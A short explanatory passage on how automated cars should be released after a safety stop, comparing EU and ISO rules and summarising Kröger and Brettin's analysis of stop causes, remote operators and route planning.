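The EU wording appears to let a car restart after checking itself, while the ISO standard does not. A self-check would avoid a backlog of requests to people, but the fault that stopped the car may also have damaged the check. A remote operator isn't fully independent either, because most of their information comes from the stopped car's sensors.

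The rules give few details about what should happen after a car stops. Kröger and Brettin list almost 30 reasons a car might stop, including a failed power supply, heavy rain, and passengers interfering with the controls. The operator has to find out which applies and choose whether to return the car to traffic, leave it where it is, or move it slowly to a better place.

A stopped car isn't always safe to move once the cause of the stop is gone. If a car stops on a highway shoulder because of heavy rain, it may be able to drive normally once the rain ends, but it still has to join fast traffic from a standstill. The operator may reasonably decide to leave it there. A car stopped in a traffic lane has much more reason to move, even if it still has a fault, but the operator's connection could fail partway through the move, or the car could swerve into another lane.

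For five of the reasons, Kröger and Brettin worked through possible sequences of events with small groups of experts. They found cases in which staying and moving would both be unacceptably risky. These exercises show what an operator may face, but not how often. They covered only private cars, so they do not settle who should coordinate the release of a fleet.

Kröger and Brettin suggest that cars should perhaps drive only where they can stop with acceptable risk. The decision about releasing a stopped car would then begin before the trip, when a company decides which roads its cars may use and how many people must be ready to help them. On a road with no safe place to stop, even a well-trained operator may have no good option.
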